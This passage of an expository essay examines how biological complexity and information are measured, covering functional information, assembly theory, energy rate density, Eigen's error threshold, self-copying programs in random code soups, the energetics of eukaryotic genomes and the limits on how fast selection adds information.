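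Szostak and Anthony Keefe ran an experiment that supplies a real value for F. In *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library* (2001), they made 6 × 10¹² proteins, each with a random stretch of 80 amino acids, and selected those that bound to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Each protein was attached to the RNA that encoded it, so they could copy the winners and repeat the selection. They ended up with four new binders, unrelated to each other or to any known protein. Four in 6 × 10¹² would mean 40.4 bits, but the procedure loses some binders, and the usual estimate from the experiment is one in 10¹¹. The function then carries

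I = −log₂ (1/10¹¹) = 11 × log₂ 10 ≈ 36.5 bits.

A chain of 80 amino acids has a capacity of 80 × log₂ 20, or about 346 bits, so binding ATP at this level uses roughly a tenth of it. The figures for RNA are similar. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* estimates that some kinds of ribozymes (RNA molecules that work as enzymes) occur about once in 10¹² or 10¹³ random sequences, or 40 to 43 bits.

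These figures are modest because the tasks are easy. Quanta Magazine's *Why Everything in the Universe Turns More Complex* (2025) describes how Szostak selected short RNA strands that bound a target, mutated the best ones and selected again. Better binders are rarer among random strands, so the functional information of the selected strands rose from round to round. The experiment directly demonstrates that selection can add information, though only for one molecule and one task.

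The same formula works for text. In *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity* (2007), Szostak, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and their colleagues imagine a ten-letter message that must bring the fire brigade to a house at the corner of Main Street and Maple Street. FIREONMAIN would work, and so would some misspellings. They guess that about 1,000 of the 26¹⁰ possible messages would work, which comes to 37 bits, though they give 36. Once a message is long enough to be clear, further letters add no bits, since any letters may follow.

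For the same reason, much of the onion's DNA adds nothing to F. If *k* extra bases can be anything, they multiply both the number of working genomes and the number of possible ones by 4ᵏ, so F stays the same. The random string scores zero for almost any task, provided someone names the task beforehand. Otherwise "being exactly this string" would count as a function and give it the full 2,048 bits. A repeated string can have a function too, since simple repeats protect the ends of chromosomes.

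Physical complexity equals functional information when a population has spread evenly over all the sequences that work. If M of N possible sequences work, the population's entropy is log₂ M and the maximum is log₂ N. Physical complexity is the difference, −log₂ (M/N), which is also Szostak's formula for functional information. Adami's method can therefore estimate from living populations the same quantity that Szostak's method measures in a test tube, as long as the population has had time to find most of the working sequences.

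Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert replaced the chosen task with survival. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its surroundings that helps the system persist. For example, a bird may remember where it has hidden seeds. A thought experiment keeps the same kind of bird and the same kind of wood but moves the seeds, so that the memories no longer match the hiding places. If the bird then starves sooner, the match helped it survive. To measure the semantic information, one scrambles as much of the match as possible without shortening the bird's survival and counts the bits that remain.

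A string on its own has no semantic information, because it isn't part of a system whose survival could depend on it. A gene in a cell has some if the cell's survival depends on how well the gene suits the conditions. A rock lasts a very long time but has none, because it would last just as long however it was correlated with its surroundings.

### A law of increasing functional information

In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023), Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues proposed a law of nature based on Szostak's measure. Under the proposed law, a system's functional information will increase whenever many of its possible configurations undergo selection for some function.

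Unlike Kolchinsky and Wolpert, Wong and colleagues define function so broadly that persistence is enough. A mineral that resists decay has survived selection for "static persistence". Stars and organisms, which last by keeping a process going, have survived selection for "dynamic persistence". Wong and colleagues add a third kind of selection, for the ability to keep inventing new functions. This lets them put minerals and animals under one law. They say that about 20 kinds of mineral, the oldest in the universe, condensed around ageing stars, and that more than 5,900 kinds are known on Earth today.

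Part of this law is arithmetic. As the required level of performance goes up, the fraction of configurations that reach it cannot grow, so functional information cannot fall. Wong and colleagues also let it rise when the range of possibilities expands. If new chemical elements double the number of possible minerals while the number of equally stable ones stays the same, every stable mineral gains one bit of functional information without changing. The law also claims that selection in nature keeps raising the standard or widening the range, and this part could be false. Testing it would require naming the function in advance and then measuring F at different times.

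The biophysicist Sara Walker doubts that anyone can measure functional information. She asked in Quanta Magazine what an experiment would look for and how it would be controlled. Hazen concedes that nobody can calculate the functional information of a single cell, and that for most physical objects the calculation is impossible even in principle. He compares the problem to the asteroid belt, whose exact motions nobody can compute, though engineers use approximations to steer spacecraft through it. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because astronomers can check an approximate orbit by observing the asteroid, but nobody has an independent observation to check an estimate of a cell's functional information.

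The biologist Stuart Kauffman welcomes the proposal but raises a different difficulty. He argues that a thing can have an unlimited number of uses, and that evolution keeps finding uses nobody could have listed beforehand. Feathers, for example, did not evolve for flight but were later used for it. If he is right, an organism has a value of functional information for each task, but no total across all tasks.

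In a published letter, Root-Bernstein objected that complexity evolves like any other trait and that the law does not account for how common simple things are. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answered that some evolving systems, such as atoms and minerals, have a ceiling, and that life may be the only one without a ceiling. They also pointed out that bacteria look simpler individually than in the communities where most of them live. This is reasonable, but a law that allows for ceilings needs a way to locate them. The reply also states that the functional information of the biosphere has "clearly increased". It may well have, but the original paper acknowledged that calculating functional information is not feasible for most complex evolving systems.

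Hazen and Wong have since made their case to the public in a book, *Time's Second Arrow* (2026). Carnegie Science, where both work, reports that Wong explains the law using the example of bartenders, who have tried many cocktail recipes and kept the delicious ones. The example shows how easily the idea extends to culture, but the measurement is missing because nobody has counted the fraction of possible drinks that taste good.

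### Assembly theory and data compression

Walker and the chemist Lee Cronin developed a measure that does not depend on function. The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps needed to build it from basic parts, when anything already built can be reused. The AC string takes ten steps, one to join A to C and nine to double the result repeatedly. The random string needs hundreds of steps because it offers few chances for reuse, and the gene also needs hundreds.

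To separate the gene from the random string, the theory also counts copies. Chance may produce one complicated object, but it is very unlikely to produce the same one again and again. If object *i* has index *aᵢ* and occurs *nᵢ* times in a sample of N objects, the total, called Assembly, is

A = Σ e^(aᵢ) (nᵢ − 1)/N.

An object that occurs once contributes nothing. Because of the exponential, ten extra steps multiply an object's contribution by about 22,000.

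Chemists can estimate a molecule's index with a mass spectrometer, without knowing how the molecule formed. Kempes and colleagues report that molecules with an index above 15 have so far turned up only in samples from living things. Hazen and colleagues argued in 2024 that some mineral structures are as complex as large biological molecules. Kempes and colleagues reply that this work ignored the number of copies and used building blocks that nobody can measure.

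A group that included the computer scientist Hector Zenil made the more basic objection that the assembly index is data compression under another name, and no better than existing methods. They compared it in particular to Huffman coding, which gives short codes to common letters, and to Lempel-Ziv methods, which build a dictionary of sequences that have already occurred and refer back to it.

Kempes and colleagues answer with counterexamples. The strings zbzbzc and zzzbbc contain the same letters in the same numbers, so Huffman coding encodes each in nine bits, but the first takes four joins to build and the second takes five. Their counterexample for Lempel-Ziv-Welch compression is a row of identical letters. Five compression steps cover 15 letters, while four joins make 16, and the gap widens quickly because each join can double the length. They also shuffled a 15-letter string 10,000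 times and found a correlation of only 0.25 between the two measures, though a string that short leaves little to compress.

They are right that the assembly index differs from both methods, and it also differs from Kolmogorov complexity. Neither of their 36-character strings repeats a pair of characters, so each needs 35 joins, although a much shorter program can produce the one that lists the digits and then the alphabet. But the counterexamples do not rule out a link to compression, because a list of joins is a description from which one can rebuild the string. Computer scientists have long studied this kind of compression, which they call grammar-based. The critics' broader point therefore stands for strings. Assembly theory adds the count of copies and a way of measuring molecules in the laboratory.

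The addition is useful only if it identifies signs of life better than ordinary compression does. Kempes and colleagues write that other measures "are not expected to be" as safe against false alarms, because they correlate weakly with the assembly index. Sorting blind samples by both methods would settle that prediction.

Counting copies does not help with the onion, because a dividing cell copies useless DNA as faithfully as useful DNA. Both therefore have a high index and many copies. Kempes and colleagues deliberately accept something like this, since they would ask whether selection produced a piece of DNA, not whether it has a function. That makes sense in a search for life on other planets, but it makes Assembly a poor guide to how complex one organism is compared with another.

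| Measure | Random string | AC repeated | Working gene | Onion against human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov complexity | About 2,048 bits | A few dozen bits | Slightly below the random string | Onion probably higher |
| Logical depth | Low | Low | Unknown | Unknown |
| Physical complexity | Zero if selection ignores it | Zero if selection ignores it | High | DNA with no effect adds nothing |
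| Functional information | Zero for almost any task | Zero for most tasks | Depends on the task | DNA with no effect adds nothing |
| Semantic information | Zero | Zero | Some, if survival depends on it | DNA with no effect adds nothing |
| Assembly index | Hundreds of steps | 10 steps | Hundreds of steps | Onion probably higher |

### Energy flow as a rival measure

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson ranks systems by energy rate density instead of information. Energy rate density is the energy that flows through each unit of mass in a given time. The Sun's value is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A resting person uses about 100 watts and weighs perhaps 70 kilograms, which gives about 1.4 watts per kilogram. The brain uses 20 watts and weighs 1.4 kilograms, which gives about 14. The ranking puts stars below animals and animals below brains, much as most people would. Its great advantage is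 that anyone can start to estimate it from simple measurements of temperature and mass.

Closer comparisons reveal problems with using power per kilogram to measure complexity. Small animals burn energy faster for their weight than large ones, so a mouse scores roughly seven times as high as a person. A kettle that draws 2,000 watts and weighs 2 kilograms when filled scores 1,000 watts per kilogram, about 70 times the figure for a brain. If engineers redesign a computer to do the same work on half the power, its score drops by half.

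Chaisson knows that machines often rank above people on his measure of complexity. In *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*, he argues that humans and their inventions are part of nature, so the same measure should apply to everything, and that his critics cannot accept that some devices are more complex than they are. But someone without a high opinion of humans could still doubt that a kettle is more complex than a brain.

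Measures of energy and information differ most for storage. Energy rate density may indicate how hard a system is working, but it cannot measure how much information the system has stored. A cell uses about as much energy to copy a useless stretch of DNA as to copy a gene of the same length. A dormant seed uses almost no energy, yet holds the plant's whole genome. Printed books use none, and that would be true even if every page were random letters.

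### Genes, brains and libraries

Testing the informational account across its whole range would require a measure that works for genes, brains and libraries. Compression, the practical stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, is the only measure researchers have tried on all three. People routinely compress DNA and text, and neuroscientists apply Lempel-Ziv methods to electrical recordings of the brain, for instance to tell whether a patient is conscious. The brain studies measure the recording rather than the brain itself, though, so a noisy electrode can raise the score. Logical depth applies in principle to anything one can write as a string, but no one has calculated it for a real genome, brain or library.

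Physical complexity is used mainly in genetics and in computer simulations of evolution. Neuroscientists measure something similar in brains, the number of bits a nerve cell's firing carries about what an animal sees or hears. This approach is harder to apply to libraries. One could compare surviving copies of a manuscript and look for passages that never vary, but scribes try to preserve every word, so constancy does not show which words matter.

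Assembly theory has been applied mainly to molecules, though Kempes and colleagues say that work on language is under way. The theory fits brains badly because no two are identical, and an object with only one copy (*n* = 1) adds nothing to the total. A manuscript that exists in one copy also adds nothing, while a bestseller adds a great deal.

Functional information could in principle cover all three. Wong and colleagues say that it applies equally to languages, computer code and scientific knowledge. For a library, one might ask what fraction of texts as long as a given repair manual would enable a reader to mend a pump. The answer would depend on the reader's language and training, just as a gene's effect depends on the cell around it. So far, researchers have measured functional information only for RNA, proteins and small computer programs. The fire message is an illustration based on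 a guess, and there is no comparable figure for a brain.

Semantic information probably comes closest to what the informational account needs, because it can be defined the same way for every system, as how much worse the system would fare if what it stores no longer matched the world. One could apply this definition to a cell with a scrambled gene, a bird with scrambled memories or a town with scrambled books. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert worked it out for a simple model of an agent looking for food, and nobody can rerun a town's history with its books scrambled. The measure would also assign no value to a novel that helps no one survive. Worldwide totals of stored data are much easier to find, but they cannot replace semantic information because they measure capacity.

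## How did chemistry come to hold information in genes?

Information can accumulate only if copying preserves it. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen calculated the longest sequence that natural selection can preserve at a given rate of copying errors. His result implies that early genes were very short, perhaps too short to encode the enzymes that would have made copying accurate enough for longer genes.

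### The error threshold

In the simplest version of Eigen's model, one sequence, the master, copies itself faster than the others, and all the others copy at the same lower rate. The ratio of the two rates is the master's superiority, σ. If copying gets each base wrong with probability *u*, a sequence of *L* bases comes out perfect with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ. The master makes σ copies in the time another sequence takes to make one, but only the perfect copies are masters. It can therefore hold its own only if

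σ(1 − *u*)ᴸ > 1.

Taking logarithms gives *L* < ln σ / −ln(1 − *u*). When *u* is small, −ln(1 − *u*) is almost equal to *u*, so the longest sequence that selection can preserve is about

*L* ≈ ln σ / *u*.

The formula can also be solved for the error threshold, the copying error rate above which selection can no longer preserve a sequence of a given length.

Suppose the master copies ten times as fast as the rest, so that ln σ is about 2.3. With one error per 100 bases, the length limit is about 230 bases. At that length roughly one copy in ten is perfect, which cancels the tenfold advantage. At 300 bases only one copy in twenty is perfect, and the master's numbers halve relative to the rest in every round. With one error per 10,000 bases, the limit rises to about 23,000 bases. At two bits per base, the two limits are 460 bits and 46,000 bits. Copying speed matters much less than accuracy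 because the limit depends on the logarithm of the speed advantage. A master that copied 100 times as fast as the rest would only double the limit.

Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model*, calculated where such a population settles when σ is 10 and the sequences have 100 units. Below an error rate of about 0.023, it clusters around the master. Above that rate, it spreads almost evenly over all possible sequences, as if there were no selection. They warn that the formula holds only when one sequence is fitter than the rest and the rest are equally fit. With other patterns of fitness the threshold can vanish, and *Biological evolution through mutation, selection, and drift* describes a case in which fitness gradually fades as errors increase. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011)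 uses a version of the limit in which length, error rate and the average harm per mutation must multiply to less than one. If each mutation reduces fitness by a tenth, one error per 100 bases then allows 1,000 bases instead of 230.

*Tempo and mode in quasispecies evolution* treats the threshold as an upper bound on the genome length of RNA viruses. The example's limit of 23,000 bases is close to the roughly 30,000 that Gillings and colleagues give for the longest RNA genomes. The comparison is rough, because σ = 10 is only an illustrative value and, on their figures, the accuracy of RNA copying varies a hundredfold.

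### Eigen's paradox and the ways out

Modern cells have enzymes that correct copying errors. Without them, according to *Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026), between one base in 100 and one in 1,000 would be copied incorrectly, which limits sequences to about 100 to 1,000 bases. But a cell needs three bases to specify each amino acid, so an enzyme of 400 amino acids, which is not unusually long, takes 1,200. Accurate copying therefore depends on enzymes encoded by long genes, but those genes can't be maintained without accurate copying, a problem known as Eigen's paradox.

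Eigen and his colleague Peter Schuster proposed the hypercycle as a way around the limit. Several short sequences, each below the limit, form a ring in which each one helps copy the next and the last helps copy the first. Ten members of 230 bases each would hold 2,300 bases in total, and none could drive out the others, because each depends on the whole ring. But a member gains nothing directly from helping its neighbour, so a mutant that receives more help and gives none will spread, and the ring then collapses.

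In 1967, Sol Spiegelman's group showed how readily selection discards information in an open pool. They put the RNA of a virus in a test tube with a ready-made copying enzyme and repeatedly moved some of the products to fresh tubes. Shorter molecules finished copying sooner, and the RNA no longer needed most of its genes, so by the 74th transfer it had lost about 83 per cent of its length.

Compartments limit the spread of selfish molecules. If the molecules are enclosed in protocells, small droplets or membrane bubbles that grow and divide, a mutant that stops helping the others damages the protocell it depends on. Protocells with cooperative molecules then divide more often. The error threshold still applies, because a protocell needs a working copy of every gene and the risk of a harmful mutation adds up across all of them. Spare copies reduce the problem, since division sometimes puts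 the good copies together in one daughter, which then outgrows the other.

Copying enzymes may also have improved in steps. Suppose selection can preserve sequences of up to 230 bases, and one sequence of that length halves the error rate. The limit then rises to 460 bases, which allows a longer and perhaps better enzyme. This can continue as long as each doubling in the enzyme's length at least halves the error rate. Otherwise, the next enzyme will be too long for selection to preserve. The limit is higher if many bases can change without harm, and it doubles if half of all mutations have no effect. Bases can often change harmlessly in RNA enzymes because their function depends on their folded shape.

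Alternatively, accurate copying of sequences may have come later. Kauffman developed the idea of an autocatalytic set in the 1980s. No molecule in such a set copies itself, but each speeds up the formation of another member, so the set as a whole grows. *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (Endres, 2025) presents this as a way out of Eigen's paradox, because the set could become more capable before anything copied a sequence. Its heredity would probably be limited, however, like that of Hillis's oil drops. At some point the set would still have to produce a molecule whose sequence could be copied, and that molecule would face the error threshold.

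These proposals are compatible. Short RNA enzymes could have helped copy one another inside protocells and gradually improved there, though nobody knows whether this happened.

### Why genes moved onto chromosomes and into DNA

In genetic centralisation, genes that had been copied separately came together on shared chromosomes, and DNA became the store of hereditary information. A small calculation shows how much a dividing protocell gains from having its genes linked on a chromosome.

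A protocell might have ten kinds of gene, with four copies of each just before it divides. If each copy goes to either daughter at random, a given daughter has a 1 in 16 chance of missing any particular gene. It receives all ten kinds with probability (15/16)¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. With 100 kinds of gene, the probability drops to about 0.16 per cent. If all the genes are on one chromosome, also present in four copies, a daughter gets the full set about 94 per cent of the time, however many genes there are.

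Genes linked on a chromosome are copied together, so a useless gene that would copy quickly on its own can no longer fill the protocell. It spreads only if the whole chromosome does, and that depends on how well the protocell grows. But a chromosome takes longer to copy than a single gene, so linkage will spread only if the benefit to protocells of having a full set of genes outweighs the slower copying.

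However, a chromosome is one long sequence, and all of it has to survive copying. A hundred genes of 230 bases make a chromosome of 23,000 bases, which in the earlier example requires an error rate of no more than one in 10,000. DNA allowed much longer chromosomes. It lacks the oxygen atom that makes RNA's backbone easy to break, and its two strands are complementary, so a cell can repair one by using the other as a pattern. With σ = 10, the limit is about 230 million bases at one error in 100 million, the least accurate DNA copying in Gillings and colleagues' range. If the last universal common ancestor had a genome of 2.5 million bases, as Moody and colleagues inferred, it needed an error rate below about one in a million, which the most accurate RNA copying would barely have achieved.

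Meanwhile, proteins took over most of the catalysis. This widened the range of possible enzymes and separated a cell's genes from its enzymes. When RNA was both gene and enzyme, a protocell that needed a thousand enzyme molecules had to make a thousand potential genes, and a mutation in any of them could pass to the next generation. A single DNA gene can direct the production of thousands of protein molecules, and a mistake in one of them is not inherited. *Origins of Life* (Walker, 2017) lists this division of labour, with DNA for storage, RNA as the intermediate and proteins for catalysis, among the features that all known life shares.

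The claim that information was the cause has a definite meaning for this step and looks strong. With one copying error per 100 bases, selection could not have maintained a genome of a million bases, however much energy was available. But copying accuracy sets only an upper limit on a genome's length, and Eigen's formula does not imply that genomes grow towards that limit.

### Self-copying programs from random code

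The error threshold applies only once something can copy itself, and we cannot tell from Earth's history how hard it was to get that far. Walker explains that life's apparently early start does not show that it begins easily, because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began. We would therefore expect to see our single example whether life is common or extremely rare.

Researchers can start a computer experiment many times. Most early experiments began with a self-copying program that someone had written, although *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza found such programs by random search. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with a "soup" of 131,072 random programs, each a string of 64 bytes in a modified version of Brainfuck, a programming language with very few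 commands. Only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, such as moving along the string, adding one to a byte or copying a byte to another place. In each round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one 128-byte program and then cut it in half again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. No rule scored the programs or favoured copying.

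In about 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers by compressing the whole soup, since many copies of one program compress far better than random bytes. One replicator was a palindrome, so when it copied itself backwards, the copy was identical to the original.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also checked whether the replicators were present by chance at the start. In runs of only 128 epochs, a takeover occurred three times in 1,000. When they inserted one working replicator, it took over in 22 per cent of runs, which suggests that random soups seldom contain one at the start. About half of the long runs still produced a takeover without any random mutation and with a fixed pattern of pairings. They concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

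Later work has weakened that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a replicator before it spreads. Two of them also worked on the 2024 paper. In the interacting soup, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average. Drawing programs completely at random took about 29 million, but this fell to 450,000 when the team made half of the bytes instructions, and to 94,000 when they also added one useful number to the mix. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find a replicator, though a replicator could not take over without it.

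Their figure of one replicator in 29 million random programs corresponds to about 25 bits of functional information, out of a capacity of 512. Estimates for some simple RNA enzymes were 40 to 43 bits. The best mix of bytes lowers the replicator figure to about 16.5 bits before any selection takes place, so the chemical make-up of the early Earth may matter as much as the time available.

The computer also supplies much that would have to arise on its own in chemistry. The language has a copy command, every program gets free running time, and strings do not fall apart between epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found no replicators in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator they could write had 60 bytes, and none arose in a variant of the language that allowed one of 25 bytes either. Replicators inserted by hand spread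 readily in both. In a version of the language Forth where one byte can copy itself, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. How easily replication starts seems to depend heavily on the length of the simplest replicator, and nobody knows that length for chemistry.

### Two bits a year

Endres estimated that the first cell needed about a billion bits of information. If these accumulated over 500 million years, the average gain was about 2 bits a year. He then assumed that the molecules within reach of a forming cell held 1 to 10 million bits in total and lasted about a day each, which gives a supply of roughly 100 bits a second. At that rate, retaining only about one bit in a billion would have been enough to reach the total in 500 million years.

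This assumes that chemistry never loses what it has gained. Endres also considered a process that drifts in one direction for a while and then changes course at random. If it keeps its direction for a year at a time, a protocell takes about 10¹⁷ years to form, or about ten million times the age of the universe. For a protocell to form within 500 million years, the process would have to keep the same direction for about 250 million years. Endres concluded that something must have retained useful molecules before Darwinian evolution began. He mentioned the idea that aliens seeded the Earth, but still regarded ordinary chemistry as a viable explanation.

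Most of the billion bits come from the size of a computer program. A minimal genome of 500 genes with 1,000 bases each holds only a million bits. Endres added the cell's structure and chemical dynamics, and estimated the dynamics from the compressed code, about 140 megabytes, of a simulation of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with a very small genome. He grants that this is almost certainly an overestimate. A simulation has to encode physics and chemistry that a real cell doesn't need to encode, and *M. genitalium* is a modern bacterium, presumably far more elaborate than a protocell. If only the genome is counted, the required rate drops to one bit every 500 years.

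The supply of 100 bits a second is also doubtful, because it measures how much information the variety of molecules in the mixture could carry, not how much of that variety would help to build a cell. The long waiting times leave out selection, which can keep gains and discard losses once a replicator exists, although there are limits on how fast it can add information. Random drift only has to get from ordinary chemistry to the first replicator, which may be a much shorter distance than to a cell. Endres's estimate is therefore better evidence that early chemistry needed some form of memory than that life was improbable.

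### Did energy or information make the eukaryotic cell possible?

Bacteria have stored their genes in DNA for billions of years, yet their genomes seldom exceed 10 million bases, far below the limit the error threshold would set. Single-celled eukaryotes can have genomes of 100 billion bases. Accurate storage may have been necessary for large genomes, but it was clearly not enough to produce them.

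Lane and Martin (2010), in *The energetics of genome complexity*, argue that bacteria lacked the energy to support more genes. Copying DNA takes only about 2 per cent of a growing microbe's energy budget, while making proteins takes about 75 per cent, so extra genes require energy mainly when the cell uses them to make proteins. An average bacterium in their data runs on 0.49 picowatts (trillionths of a watt) and has 5,000 genes, while an average protozoan, a single-celled eukaryote, runs on 2,286 picowatts and has 20,000 genes. The protozoan has roughly 1,200 times as much power per gene.

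Lane and Martin argue that a bacterium cannot simply grow larger, because it produces energy at its outer membrane and its volume increases faster than its surface. It would also need genes close to every stretch of membrane to control energy production. The giant bacterium *Epulopiscium* carries up to 600,000 copies of its whole genome, spread along its membrane. Mitochondria solve this problem with much less DNA, because they have kept only the few genes they need there. Lane and Martin calculate that a bacterium enlarged to the size of a protozoan, with as many genes, would have about 230,000 times less power per gene than the protozoan. They conclude that mitochondria allowed genomes to expand some 200,000-fold.

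That figure depends heavily on the enlarged bacterium needing extra genomes. In the example, it has 50 times the radius and so 2,500 times the surface area. If its power rose in proportion to its surface area and one genome were enough, it would have about 60 femtowatts (thousandths of a picowatt) for each of 20,000 genes, only about half the protozoan's 115.

Lynch and Marinov (2015), in *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, reject the argument. They found that the share of a cell's lifetime energy use that goes to a gene falls as cells get larger, in bacteria and eukaryotes alike. In a large cell, an extra gene may use too little energy for selection to remove it. *Evolutionary scaling of maximum growth rate with organism size* reports that a single extra base of DNA takes about 100 molecules of ATP, compared with about 10 billion for a whole cell the size of *E. coli*, a disadvantage of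 one in 100 million. In a yeast cell, which is 100 times larger, the disadvantage is one in 10 billion. According to *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, selection cannot act on effects smaller than about one divided by the effective population size, which is roughly the number of individuals that contribute to the next generation. For bacteria that number is around 100 million, so selection can just about remove a useless base, but in yeast useless DNA can build up.

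In *Membranes, energetics, and evolution across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide* (2017), Lynch and Marinov also found no jump in energy use between bacteria and eukaryotes once they allowed for cell size. Membrane did not seem to be scarce either. The enzyme that makes ATP covers only about 1 per cent of a bacterium's membrane, and the total outer surface area of a cell's mitochondria was never more than five times the area of the cell's own membrane.

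In *Elusive data underlying debate at the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, Martin and colleagues then checked 80 of the 246 published values behind the 2017 paper and reported that more than half had been altered or did not appear in the cited sources. In *Response to Martin and colleagues*, Lynch and Marinov (2018) replied that they had already addressed this and that their conclusions stood.

Martin (2025), in *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis*, disputes how Lynch and Marinov calculate the ATP needed to make an amino acid. Their figure of 23.5 ATP per amino acid includes the ATP a cell could have made by burning the ingredients instead of using them. Martin counts only the ATP that *E. coli* spends when it grows on glucose and gets about 0.3. He argues that a growing cell must have amino acids, so it cannot burn the ingredients instead.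 On the higher figure, *E. coli* would have to extract 96 ATP from each glucose molecule, but the maximum is about 27.

This is a serious objection to the absolute energy estimates, but less so to the trend with cell size. Lynch and Marinov use the same energy per amino acid for every organism, and inflating that figure equally for large and small cells should leave the trend much the same. Martin answers that using one figure for all metabolisms hides the difference that mattered. He thinks the host was a methanogen, a microbe that lives on hydrogen and carbon dioxide and has to make its own amino acids. Genes from its new partner would have let it import them instead, freeing enough ATP to assemble a second cell's worth of protein. But that is roughly a doubling, far short of 200,000-fold, and Martin accepts that a host that already fed on organic matter would have gained little. Kay and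 colleagues' finding that much of the cell's machinery came before mitochondria is another problem for the energy account.

The case against energy does not establish that information was the cause. If Lynch and Marinov are right, genomes grew because selection was too weak to keep them small, and much of the new DNA could store information but held little. Copying speed is a more promising explanation. *Multidomain ribosomal protein trees and the planctobacterial origin of neomura (eukaryotes, archaebacteria)* favors it over Lane and Martin's explanation. Most bacteria copy a chromosome from a single starting point. *E. coli* takes about 40 minutes to copy 4.6 million bases, and at that pace 3 billion bases would take 18 days. Eukaryotes start at many points at once, so a larger genome need not take longer to copy. On this view, a better way of processing information removed a limit on genome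 size. However, Lane and Martin point out that some bacteria divide their genome into several separately copied pieces and have remained simple.

Even Lane did not think that energy alone enlarged the genome. Lane (2011), in *Energetics and genetics across the prokaryote-eukaryote divide*, called the energy from mitochondria "permissive, not prescriptive". He argued that this energy removed the pressure to discard genes, while DNA from the bacterial partner made the genome grow. Moving genes to the nucleus also saved resources, because a typical cell keeps two copies of a nuclear gene but hundreds to hundreds of thousands of copies of a gene in its mitochondria or chloroplasts (*The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*). This was genetic centralisation again, but this time the advantage was largely that it saved energy. The case for information as the cause is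 therefore weaker for the eukaryotic cell than for the move to DNA, because information and energy may each have removed a limit, and no one has yet separated their effects.

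## How fast can selection add information, and how did nervous systems get round the limit?

Even when copying is accurate enough to keep a genome intact, selection can add information to it only at a limited rate. Selection works through differences in how many offspring individuals leave, and a species cannot lose more offspring than it produces. Since 1961, researchers have tried to calculate this limit in bits per generation. Their estimates for humans range from about one bit to about 10,000.

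### What a bit of adaptation costs

The geneticist Motoo Kimura made the first calculation. In *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961), he defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that a genetic make-up would arise by chance. Suppose one individual in 1,024 carries a useful variant of a gene, and selection spreads it until everyone has it. The probability that a random individual has the variant rises from 1/1,024 to 1, so the population gains log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

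The spread has a cost, because carriers can take over only if everyone else leaves fewer offspring. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had worked out this cost in 1957. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries the variant, and let carriers have a small advantage *s*. In each generation *p* rises by about *sp*(1 − *p*), and the average individual is less fit than a carrier by *s*(1 − *p*). This shortfall is called the load. The load per unit of increase in *p* is therefore

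*s*(1 − *p*) / *sp*(1 − *p*) = 1/*p*.

Adding this up from the starting share *p*₀ to 1 gives a total load of −ln *p*₀, because the advantage *s* cancels out. A variant with a 10 per cent advantage takes about 70 generations to go from 1 in 1,024 to half the population, and one with a 1 per cent advantage takes about 700, but the total load over the whole spread is 6.9 in both cases. This means selection has to remove about 6.9 times as many individuals as are alive at any one time.

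As de Vladar and Barton (2011) explain in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Kimura noticed that Haldane's cost equals the information gained, in different units. Dividing a load of 6.9 by ln 2 gives 10 bits. *Fruit of Preterition*, a post that collects these results, calls this quantity the variant's surprisal. Rarer variants have higher surprisal, so spreading them imposes a larger load.

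Kimura used a theoretical argument to put the load at 0.199 per generation, enough for selection to add about 0.29 bits. He estimated that animals had accumulated some 10⁸ bits, or 12.5 megabytes, in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian, which implies a generation every year or so. Haldane's limit was stricter for slow breeders. Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian selection in a finite population*, cites Haldane's conclusion that mammals could not replace genes with better variants much faster than one per 300 generations.

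### Counting offspring

Robert Worden derived a limit in 1995 that depends only on how many offspring a species has. He restated and defended it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022). If each pair has N offspring and the population stays the same size, two of them survive to breed on average. Selection can therefore do no better than choose one in every N/2, and the most information a species can gain in the long run is about

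log₂ (N/2) bits per generation.

If each pair has four offspring, selection can add at most 1 bit of information per generation. With sixteen offspring, an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), the limit is 3 bits. Each doubling of the number of offspring adds only one bit. All of the species' traits share this gain, so if half a bit goes to the immune system in one generation, only the rest is left for the brain and everything else.

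Worden counts information in bodies and behaviour, not in DNA. If half of one species has blue eyes and half brown, while every member of another has blue, the second species has one more bit of information for eye colour. Halving the spread of body weights around the same average also adds a bit. A species can gain information faster than the limit in short bursts. For example, if moles had lost their eyes through a single genetic switch but kept the genes for building them, their descendants could recover this complex organ within a few generations.

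Worden concedes that the mathematics in his 1995 paper was not rigorous. He spent most of the paper trying to show that the limit still holds under sexual reproduction, and this is the part critics attacked.

### What sex changes

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome has G positions, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and only the fitter half goes on to breed.

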